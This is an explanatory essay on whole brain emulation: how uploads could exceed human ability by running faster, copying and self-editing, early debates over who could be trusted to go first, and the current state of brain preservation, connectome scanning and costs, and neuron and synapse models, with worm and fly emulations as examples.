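# Whole brain emulation as a route to the first transhuman mind, and who should be trusted with it

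## What a brain emulation is and why it could become the first transhuman mind

Whole brain emulation is the proposed technique of scanning a brain in fine detail and using the scan to build a computer model that behaves as that brain would. No one has yet done this for a human or any other mammal. A human mind running as software would escape several biological limits, because its operators could run it faster than a living brain, copy it, and alter its workings. An emulated person might therefore become the first transhuman mind, meaning a mind clearly more capable than any unaided human.

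### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where it means that one program reproduces the low-level workings of another program or of a machine. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the causes inside it, at some suitable level of description.

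A footnote in the same report makes the difference exact. Take a system with a state x, a rule f that turns the present state and the inputs I into the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from how the states are labelled. This definition is hard for a brain emulation to meet, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences between two runs grow until the runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation's behaviour stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. An emulated person should say things the living person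 might well have said, even if they aren't exactly what that person would have said.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues kept this distinction and added thresholds in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). They count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the biological brain. They also define a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that meets minimum standards for such things as the accuracy of its wiring, the variety of its cell types and how much its connections change with experience. A model that meets these standards may still be a bad emulation, because they measure faithfulness, or how well the model's predictions match the biological brain, separately.

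Their illustration is a large language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, trained on one person's diary. Such a model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diarist never wrote down, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory from the trace the event left there, or report that it had none. The diary model fails because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same text.

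The same gap affects behaviour. A diary records how its writer behaved in situations she met and chose to describe, but nobody has yet faced the kind of situation that matters here, such as having a hundred times as long to think as everyone else. A simulation's behaviour there would be a guess extrapolated from text. An emulation would act from the person's actual dispositions, which are a better basis for prediction but don't guarantee good behaviour, since they may never have been tested in a comparable way.

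### Uploads and generic emulations

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible levels of success. They exclude "partial" emulations, which cover only single subsystems or small volumes of tissue. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of human beings. At the next level, an "individual" emulation would also keep most of the original brain's memories and skills, and its activity would resemble that brain's more than any other's. They suggest that people who knew an animal should be able to recognise its individual emulation. They list consciousness and personal identity as still higher levels but do not examine either.

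An upload is an emulation of one particular person, with that person's memories and character. A generic emulation is a working model of a human brain built from many people's data, and it does not reproduce any one of them. Engineers might well build the generic kind first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, interprets current expert forecasts as pointing towards "an aggregate generic brain" and not one that preserves a personality. It also attributes most of the differences between individuals to the brain's wiring, and fewer to the rules by which neurons change with activity. If that is right, researchers could work out the rules largely once for everybody, but each upload would need its own full scan.

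Only an upload raises the question of whom to trust, because only an upload is somebody. A candidate for uploading has a history. She has kept or broken promises, people have known her for decades, and those who choose can compare her with other candidates before anyone scans anything. A generic emulation has no such past. Its makers would have to judge it as they would any newly built mind, by how they made it and how it performed in tests. (The people who control the computers need watching in both cases.)

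### Running faster

A faithful emulation of an ordinary person would start out as an ordinary person. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually have the capacity to emulate it, and that an emulation would amount to artificial intelligence of at least human level. He needs a further premise to get from there to what he calls AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The usual reasons for accepting that premise are that an emulation could be sped up, copied and edited.

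Running an emulation faster is the enhancement that requires the least understanding from engineers. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition allows an emulation to run at a different pace from the original, so a fast upload is still the same person in their sense. At 100 times human speed, an emulated mathematician could spend a century on a problem in one calendar year, which is longer than two full human careers. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that even a mind running only 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom imagines an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed and writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

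Chalmers does not count any of this as greater intelligence, since he treats speed and intelligence as independent. He has a point, because someone who can't understand a problem may still not understand it after a hundred years. But capability is broader than intelligence in his sense, and no unaided human can do a century of continuous thinking in a year.

Fast uploads could also shorten the wait for still faster ones. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and those designers are uploads running on the chips they design, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years. Chalmers and Sotala both describe this "speed explosion", and both note that physical limits on computing speed would stop it, as would the time factories need to build each new generation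 of machines.

The outside world would also limit a fast mind in more ordinary ways. In his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, observed that people learn most jobs by working alongside others, so the first uploads might gain little from running much faster than their colleagues. He also wondered whether a mind would go mad, or lose its ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. At 100 times human speed, an upload would accumulate a few hundred years of experience in a few calendar years.

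Estimates of how fast an upload could run differ by a factor of thousands. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues from transistor switching speeds that 2025 hardware could support human-style thought at 10,000 times human speed, even if reproducing each signal from a neuron took a thousand consecutive switching steps. The LessWrong analysis considers the whole machine, including the memory needed to hold the state of every synapse. Its summary estimates that an emulation could run at up to about five times real time and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or about $175 million to $700 million for a year of continuous use. The two estimates are compatible because the first is based on the speed of individual components and the second on a complete machine that a buyer could assemble. Such a machine would allow up to about five years of thought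 in a calendar year, and a century of thought in that time would require better hardware.

More processors would not automatically close the gap. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from n processors as 1/((1−f) + f/n), where f is the share of the work that can run in parallel. If 1 percent of a program must run in sequence, no number of processors will make it more than 100 times faster than on one. Sotala suggests that a mind might instead use spare parallel hardware as something like a larger working memory, which would let it pursue more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision.

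### Making copies

A human takes two or three decades to become productive, but a copy of an upload would be productive at once because it would start with everything the original had learned. Hanson describes reading out the state of one emulated brain and writing it into another, which produces two identical minds that then diverge as their experiences differ. A stored copy would also serve as a backup, so an upload destroyed in an accident would lose only its experiences since the last save.

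Copying would let a person do more without making any single copy smarter. A hundred copies of one engineer could work on a hundred parts of a design without having to train each other. Sotala, drawing on earlier work by Carl Shulman, adds that operators could save an upload while it was rested and motivated, then start a fresh copy from that saved state whenever the current one tired. The *Digital People FAQ* on the blog Cold Takes combines copying with changes in speed, describing temporary copies that run fast to finish a job and then retire to a slower pace.

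Hanson suspected that a family of copies would do worse in occupations that depend on varied thinking, since all its members would think alike. This also matters for trust, because every copy would share any fault in the original's character. Hardware would also limit the number of emulations. The LessWrong analysis projects that the world's stock of AI chips will be equivalent to about 40 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2026, and its central estimate is that one emulation would need 20,000 H100s. At that rate, all the world's AI chips together could run about 2,000 emulations.

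### Editing the mind

Editing could take an upload furthest beyond human ability, but it also carries the greatest risk of losing the original person. Sotala describes how an upload could imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or altered genes by changing its emulated neurons. It might remove boredom and fatigue, or add whole faculties. Sotala discusses one such proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "codic cortex", which would perceive the structure of computer code much as the visual cortex perceives objects. A change that made the upload better at finding further changes could lead to repeated self-improvement. Such self-enhancement would meet even Chalmers's stricter test, since it could raise intelligence as well as speed.

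An upload would probably not know how to improve its own mind, and neither would anyone else, because a brain might be emulated without being fully understood. Hanson compared uploading to "porting" a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as she knows the language it is written in. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise hold that emulating a brain requires detailed data on its parts and the local rules they follow, but comparatively little insight into why the whole thing works. This is also why emulation looks attainable before there is a full theory of the mind.

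An upload could get around this by trial and error. It could make thousands of copies of itself, try a different change on each, test them at length, keep the ones that improved and delete the rest. Sotala describes this method and concedes that some changes could do harm that takes a long time to show. Some changes may even hide the harm they do. For example, an upload distressed by the deaths of friends might edit itself to believe they were alive, and then have no wish to correct the belief. The method also treats a large number of minds as disposable, though they may be people. Each copy would also need 20,000 processors, so the chip supply just described could not support thousands of them.

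Running an emulation faster or copying it leaves the original person's causal structure in place, at least at first. Editing replaces some of that structure, and after enough edits the result is no longer an emulation of the person who was chosen. Each edit would also make evidence about her character less relevant, so her old friends might be least able to vouch for the most capable upload.

### The early argument over who goes first

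Hanson wrote his essay for the magazine *Extropy*, and much of the argument about trust soon followed on the Extropians mailing list, whose members were the magazine's natural readers. Anders Sandberg was an influential member, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), and Nick Bostrom, his later co-author, also posted there. Bostrom (1998) wanted any superintelligence to have a strong desire to live by a moral system that valued human survival. A participant who signed himself den Otter was less willing to rely on another mind's goodwill. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), he argued that a rational person would delay the Singularity, the expected runaway growth of greater-than-human intelligence, until he could transcend human limits himself. Michael Lorrey replied that somebody had to be first, and asked den Otter whom he trusted. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in the same thread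 that he would trust no mind, including his own, whose source code he could not read. The dispute continued on SL4, a list for the most extreme future technologies. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes SL4 as splitting off from the Extropians, and *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. A contributor to the SL4 thread *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* warned readers to be absolutely sure what they were doing before they began to improve themselves.

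Hanson argued that uploads would come first if designing an intelligent machine from scratch proved very hard. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, so an upload may arrive in a world that already contains minds greater than its own. The worry about power does not depend entirely on which comes first. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* argued that large differences in power have invited abuse throughout history and that uploading would permit larger differences than ever before. Another participant was unpersuaded and expected people to put enormous effort into a plan once uploading looked practical. The planners would have to determine whether anyone can turn a living person into a working upload and whether the resulting mind would deserve to be trusted.

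## Preserving and scanning a human brain

To upload a person, engineers would need a map of that person's brain showing every neuron and every connection between neurons. Neuroscientists call such a map a connectome. To make one, they fix the brain with chemicals, cut or swell the tissue, image it through microscopes, trace the neurons through the images by computer, and correct the computer's mistakes. They have completed all these steps for worms and flies, and some of them for samples of mouse and human cortex about a millimetre across. A human brain is more than a million times larger than those samples by volume.

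### Fixing the tissue

Brain tissue begins to break down soon after blood stops reaching it. To prepare an animal's brain for mapping, laboratories therefore pump fixative through the animal's blood vessels as they kill it, then remove the brain. Fixatives such as formaldehyde hold the cells in place by bonding proteins to one another. Electrical activity stops permanently, but the membranes, the synapses and many of the proteins inside them remain.

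There is less evidence for human brains. The largest piece mapped in detail is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy. Its synapses are clearly visible, so fixation can preserve human wiring when the tissue is fresh. After an ordinary death, a brain may go without blood for hours before fixation can begin. A candidate for uploading could avoid that delay only if a team stood ready at the moment of death, or if the fixation itself killed her.

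Size is another difficulty, because the chemicals have to reach every part of the tissue evenly. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) reports that staining methods can now penetrate a whole mouse brain, but a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume.

Even if a brain is well fixed, the person's memories may not have survived. Researchers can see that the synapses in fixed tissue are intact, but to check a memory they would have to read it from a map of the brain or run a model built from that map, and no one has a working emulation of any mammal. Anyone who preserves a brain today in the hope of a later scan is betting that the fixed structure holds enough information to recover the memories.

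### Why a fine enough scan destroys the brain

The smallest parts that matter are much too small for an ordinary microscope to resolve. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, with a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres between its two sides, and that the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. Researchers therefore want each point in the three-dimensional image to cover only 10 to 20 nanometres of tissue.

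No known method comes close to this throughout a living brain. Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate details less than about 250 nanometres apart, and because brain tissue scatters light, they can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. Functional MRI covers the whole brain but averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. Electrodes can record single neurons, but they have to pierce the tissue and can reach only a few thousand cells. The brain also moves with every heartbeat and breath, which would blur a slow, fine scan even if the other problems were solved.

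X-rays look more promising because they pass through several millimetres of tissue and can resolve details of about 30 nanometres, but the doses required damage the tissue. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of synchrotron laboratories, plans to X-ray an entire human brain, but the brain will be dead and cut into slabs two to three millimetres thick. The target resolution of 300 nanometres is fine enough to follow long-distance fibres but too coarse to show synapses.

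That leaves methods that take the brain apart, and these allow only one attempt per person. If a team scanned someone and later learned that the model needed data on a protein they had not stained for, they could not go back and collect it. This is a strong reason to use animals to work out what a scan has to record before anyone scans a human.

### Electron microscopes and swollen tissue

Electron microscopy has produced every complete connectome so far. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which collect in membranes and make the outlines of cells visible. They then either cut the tissue into slices 30 to 40 nanometres thick and image each one, or repeatedly image the surface of a block and shave off a thin layer. The fastest machines scan with 91 electron beams at once. The slices are fragile, and researchers working on one large mouse dataset lost some and had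 to reconstruct the volume in separate pieces.

An electron microscope image shows where a synapse is and how large it is, but it does not distinguish between kinds of receptor protein. These proteins help determine how strongly and quickly the receiving neuron responds, so researchers building a model from such images have to infer the strength and speed of the response from shape or other data.

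Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, physically enlarges tissue so that a microscope can resolve finer detail. Technicians soak a section of fixed brain in the ingredients of a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. Once the gel has set, they loosen the proteins from one another and add water, which makes the gel swell and the tissue expand with it. They can repeat the process with a second swelling gel. One protocol enlarges tissue about 24 times in each direction, so that details 15 nanometres apart end up 360 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to separate. But 24-fold expansion also multiplies the volume to be imaged by 24³, or 13,824.

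In 2025, researchers used a method called LICONN to show that they could trace all the neurons in a sample of tissue prepared this way. They expanded mouse cortex and hippocampus about 16-fold and imaged them with a standard light microscope, reaching a resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. After people had corrected the tracing, it was as accurate as good electron microscope work. The researchers could also add glowing antibodies that stick to chosen proteins, which marked the two sides of each synapse and distinguished excitatory from inhibitory synapses. Another antibody revealed gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, which are hard to find with an electron microscope.

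LICONN recorded about 17 million image points a second, compared with 100 to 200 million for a 91-beam electron microscope in continuous use. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slower speed to the microscope, not the preparation, so faster optics could narrow the gap. The mechanical problems may be harder to solve. Swelling can distort tissue over long distances. A human brain expanded 24-fold could also be more than 3.5 metres long, so it would have to be cut into blocks, and Collins and colleagues find no reliable way to do this with a large brain, either before or after expansion.

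### Tracing neurons and correcting the errors

After imaging, software aligns the images and identifies which points belong to the same cell. If the images are 20 nanometres apart, an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 of them. A mistake in any one can break the traced axon in two or join it to a neighbour, and people then have to find and fix the mistake. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that correcting about 1,500 neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex took more than a million edits, which is more than 650 per neuron.

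Correction has therefore dominated the projected cost of large maps. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British medical charity Wellcome, estimates that correcting a map of a whole mouse brain with the technology of the time might take about 100,000 person-years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) breaks Wellcome's cost estimate into $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and tracing, and $7 billion to $21 billion for correction, which is 86 to 95 percent of the total.

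Even 100,000 person-years could be too low an estimate for a mouse brain, since it allows only about three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the time needed for the local axon of a single pyramidal neuron, one of the hardest kinds to trace, at about 40 hours. For the human sample, reviewers needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years.

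Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, reduces this work by judging the shapes of whole neurons. Older software mostly decides whether two fragments belong together from a small patch of image. PATHFINDER generates many ways of joining the fragments, and a second network, trained on neurons that people have already checked, scores how plausible each resulting shape is. An axon that doubles back or sprouts a dendrite would score badly. On high-quality images of mouse cortex, the system let a person correct up to 84 times as much tissue in a given time. If that gain held throughout a brain, Wellcome's 100,000 person-years would fall to about 1,200, which a large organisation could manage. The human figure would still be nearly two million person-years, so mapping a human brain would require almost fully automatic correction.

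E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation in California, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its PRISM method uses viruses to carry genes for 18 slightly different proteins into a living mouse's brain. Each neuron receives a random selection of these genes and fills with the proteins they encode. Technicians later expand the tissue and use antibodies to test for each protein in turn, which gives every labelled neuron an 18-digit code of ones and zeros. There are 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 possible codes, excluding the one for no proteins. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 percent of cells in the pilot study, which covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of hippocampus, had a code that no other cell shared.

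The codes make the software less likely to merge neighbouring neurons whose codes differ, and let it reconnect two pieces of one neuron across a gap by matching their codes. Together, these improvements let it trace labelled neurons eight times as far before making an error. Park and colleagues also reconnected fibres across gaps of hundreds of micrometres, which would make losing a few slices much less serious. Payne and colleagues suggest combining the codes with methods that judge shape, such as PATHFINDER.

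Barcoding a human brain would be much harder than barcoding a small part of a mouse's. The viruses would have to reach nearly every neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite a recent virus, delivered through the bloodstream, that reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. A human brain would also need more codes. They calculate that even with 25 proteins, about 10 million of its neurons would share a code with a neuron they connect to, though the neurons' positions would often distinguish them. Because only living neurons can make the proteins, a candidate would have to accept gene delivery throughout her brain before the scan, and barcoding could not be used on a brain already in storage.

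### What has been mapped

The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986. Researchers traced about 300 neurons by hand, combining images from several worms. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) counts nine more worms and two fruit flies with complete wiring diagrams. The adult fly brain published in 2024 has about 140,000 neurons and came from a female. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reported that the team also planned to map a male. Other groups have mapped the brain of a fly larva and, in both sexes, the ventral nerve cord, which is the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord.

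Larval zebrafish come next in size. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one fish and then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Software had traced its neurons by 2025, and Schons expected the corrected map in 2026. Because the wiring and the activity come from the same animal, modellers can test whether the wiring predicts the activity.

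Only fragments of mammalian brains have been mapped. The Allen Institute, which helped to map a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, still described that work in May 2026 as covering "a portion" of the region. The mouse sample contains about 100,000 neurons, and by the 2025 count people had fully corrected the reconstructions of about 2 percent of them. The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, and makes up less than a millionth of a human brain. Its first release included 104 corrected cells.

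Costs have fallen much faster for small animals than for mammals. Schons puts the cost of the first worm map at about $16,500 per neuron and that of recent maps of small animals at about $100. For rodents, correcting the map alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron, because each neuron is larger and has more branches. A budget of $1 billion would require the total cost to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost $86 billion.

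### Scaling up to a human brain

At 10 nanometres per image point, a cube of tissue one centimetre wide measures a million points along each edge and contains 10¹⁸ points in all. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres therefore contains

1,200 × 10¹⁸ = 1.2 × 10²¹ image points.

At two bytes per point, the raw images would fill 2.4 zettabytes, about 15 percent of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. The disks alone would cost $26 billion at the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte that Collins and colleagues use. However, researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without noticeably harming the tracing. Compressing the images this much as they arrived would cut the cost to about $200 million, so storage need not be the obstacle.

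Imaging time is harder to reduce. Zanichelli and colleagues start from a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, which contains 5 × 10¹⁷ points at the same resolution. One 91-beam electron microscope, working day and night, would cover about 2 × 10⁸ points a second after allowing for stoppages:

5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years.

Twenty such microscopes would need four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so scanning it at the same rate would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

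This mouse scan is a projection, although at least one later cost analysis describes it as if it had taken place. No whole mouse connectome exists. Wellcome projected that twenty microscopes would need about five years for the scan, and in 2023 it treated the complete map as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

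Actual scans have also been slower than the projection. The table shows how long one microscope would take to scan a human brain at several rates, using figures from Collins and colleagues and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Method | Size of image point (nm) | Price per microscope | Years for one microscope to image a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam electron microscope, rate achieved on the human sample | 4 × 4 × 33 | $4 million | 1,050,000 |
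| Multi-beam electron microscope, projected rate | 10 × 10 × 10 | $0.5–10 million | 190,000 |
| Beam-deflection electron microscope, projected rate | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | $500,000 | 333,000 |
| LICONN, achieved rate | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 | A few hundred thousand dollars | 940,000 |
| Light-sheet microscope with 4.5-fold expansion, hypothetical | 12.4 × 12.4 × 30 | $300,000 | 11,400 |

Most of the disagreement about cost comes from the last row. A light-sheet microscope is much faster than one that scans point by point because it illuminates a whole plane of tissue at once. A project that bought 11,400 of these microscopes and finished in a year would spend about $3.4 billion on them. Another estimate, about $4 billion, is based on LICONN with optics 56 times as fast, which would match the speed of a light-sheet microscope called ExA-SPIM. But Collins and colleagues leave ExA-SPIM out of their comparison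 because, even if the tissue were expanded 24-fold, its image points would be about 42 nanometres wide and 104 deep, probably too coarse to trace every neuron.

At the other end, Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. He multiplies the cost of a first mouse connectome by about 1,000, keeps today's prices for equipment and storage, and assumes that software will do nearly all the correction. Electron microscopes alone would cost a similar amount. Completing 190,000 microscope-years of work in five years would require 38,000 machines, or about $150 billion at $4 million each.

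The low estimates cover microscopes but not the staff and laboratories needed to prepare more than a million cubic millimetres of tissue, while Schons's estimate covers a whole project at current prices. The low estimates also assume an imaging method that no one has yet run in full. The lattice light-sheet machine behind the $3.4 billion figure has imaged mouse tissue at 2-fold expansion, which showed axons well but missed some dendrites and synapses, and the 4.5-fold version exists only as a calculation.

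The $3.4 billion estimate is also based on imaging each piece of tissue only once. PRISM needed seven rounds of staining and imaging to read its 18 barcode proteins and five synaptic markers. Seven rounds for a human brain would raise the cost to about $24 billion if the project still had to finish in a year. The cost of a human scan therefore depends partly on how many kinds of molecule an emulation needs to include, which neuroscientists do not yet know.

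## Turning a brain map into a working mind

Neuroscientists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* for 40 years, but no one has yet built a model from it that does everything the worm does. A scan of dead tissue supplies only part of what modellers need to turn a wiring map into a working model. They also have to add rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs, values for the strength and speed of each connection, and rules for how connections change with experience.

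### What the map leaves out

Modellers usually write a connectome as a grid of numbers, A, in which Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Almost all the entries are zero, since only about 0.01 percent of the possible pairs of neurons in a fly's brain connect directly. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that these numbers omit the current that each synapse passes, the delay before the signal arrives, and the electrical properties that determine how readily a neuron fires.

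Neurons also send signals along routes that a wiring map does not show. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate worm neurons one at a time and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often did not follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they do not touch. Worms make more than 300 of these chemicals, called neuropeptides, and no model of the worm yet includes them.

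### Equations for a single neuron

Most neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. The simplest common model that produces spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

If u reaches the threshold θ, the neuron fires a spike and u returns to a reset value.

Here u is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, t is time, u_rest is the resting voltage, R is the membrane's electrical resistance, and I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons or the senses. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage returns to u_rest when the input stops.

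A steady current pushes the voltage towards u_rest + RI, so the neuron fires only if that level is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, τ is 20 milliseconds, and the voltage returns to rest after each spike. An input with RI = 14 millivolts will never make the neuron fire. An input with RI = 20 millivolts brings the voltage to threshold in 20 × ln(20/5), or about 28 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 36 times a second.

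This model is cheap to run, at 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond, but it simply declares that a spike has happened. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, published in 1952 after experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, calculates the spike from the flow of charged atoms through the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the membrane voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is again the incoming current. The three terms after I are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each g is the largest possible conductance for that current, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, so the computer tracks four changing quantities instead of one. The model reproduces the shape of real spikes,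 but it takes a few hundred to well over a thousand operations to simulate one millisecond.

Both models treat the neuron as a single point, but a real neuron branches like a tree, and the voltage in a distant branch can differ from the voltage in the cell body. A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into pieces, gives each piece its own equation, and lets current flow between neighbours. A branch can then produce a local spike, or respond strongly only when several inputs arrive together. Some models use thousands of compartments, though two to five may often be enough.

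More detailed neuron models also need more data. A Hodgkin-Huxley model needs values for the neuron's ion channels, which electron microscope images do not show, and a multi-compartment model may need different values for each branch. Nobody has established how much of this detail a faithful emulation requires.

### How connections change

The equations above cover what happens within milliseconds. Over the next few seconds, a synapse that has just been active may respond more strongly than usual, or more weakly because it has used up some of its chemical transmitter. Modellers describe these short-term changes with standard equations, such as the Tsodyks-Markram model, which tracks how much transmitter a synapse has left and how much each spike releases.

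Lasting changes take minutes to hours, and they are a large part of how a brain stores what it learns. One well-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, makes the change in a synapse's strength, Δw, depend on the order in which the two neurons fire:

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0, and Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

The connection between two neurons strengthens if the sender fires just before the receiver and weakens if it fires just after. Δt is the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's spike. A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move further apart. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones, which changes the wiring map.

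These plasticity rules are the least understood part of the problem. To learn how they work in a living brain, researchers would need to watch the same synapses for hours or days, but the methods that show a whole brain's synapses clearly destroy the tissue. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, and rules like the one above fit many such experiments. But experimenters stimulate these cells in artificial patterns, so the rules may not hold for natural activity. Lasting change also depends on sleep, hormones and new proteins, none of which appears in the formula.

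One possible way to learn the rules for how neurons respond is to grow neurons of known types, stimulate them in chosen ways, and examine each one at a set time afterwards. By a rough estimate, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. Errors in the rules could alter an upload's personality even if the scan were perfect.

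Without lasting plasticity, a model cannot form lasting memories, because the only things that change in it are voltages, currents and the short-term state of its synapses, all of which fade. If a neuron's voltage has a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the direct effect of an input shrinks to almost nothing (e⁻⁵⁰ of its original size) after one second. Loops of neurons can keep a signal going for longer, as when someone holds a telephone number in mind, but once the activity stops, the model keeps no record of it. A person emulated in this way might remember her childhood, because those memories were in the wiring when she was scanned, yet forget a conversation soon after it ended. She could not learn a job or remember a promise she had made that morning.

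### Worms

A shortage of measurements of how the worm's neurons behave has held up efforts to emulate it. Computing power has not been the obstacle. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm has about 300.

The worm is hard to record despite its small size. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons. In one large dataset, researchers recorded about 60 worms for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two images a second. Researchers also have to combine data from different animals, even though 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

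BAAIWorm, published in 2024, is the most complete worm model so far. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons, each with many compartments, and 14 types of ion channel. Its builders checked five neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and assigned values to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then connected the network to a simulated body with 96 muscles, so that the worm moves in response to what it senses, and moving changes what it senses next. The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, sent signals only from the neurons to the body.

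BAAIWorm, a simulated worm, crawls towards food in a realistic zigzag. When its builders removed the connections between neurons, it could no longer move forward properly, which is good evidence that the network produces the movement. The match to real brain activity is less impressive. The builders compared how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons was correlated in the model and in real worms, and found a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. They had also adjusted the synapses to reproduce recorded activity, so the comparison measures the model's fit to known data more than its ability to predict new data. The model's connections do not change with experience.

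Simeon and colleagues trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks, which are simulations rather than emulations, could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Based on how quickly errors fell as they added data, they estimated that predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

### Flies

Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had a much better map to work with. In 2024, they published a model of about 127,400 neurons from an adult female fly's brain, joined by more than 50 million synapses. Every neuron was a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with the same threshold, time constant and other properties. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i was

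wᵢⱼ = W × sⱼ × nᵢⱼ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses, sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is a single number for the whole brain. The researchers set W using a feeding circuit that they already understood. They made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, and chose the value at which a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart reached about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

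The researchers tested the model on how flies feed and groom their antennae. They activated taste or touch neurons in the model and compared the resulting activity with recordings from real flies. They also silenced neurons in the model and in living flies, and used light to check whether activating particular neurons was enough to trigger a behaviour. Of 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct. The model also suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, and the experiments supported this.

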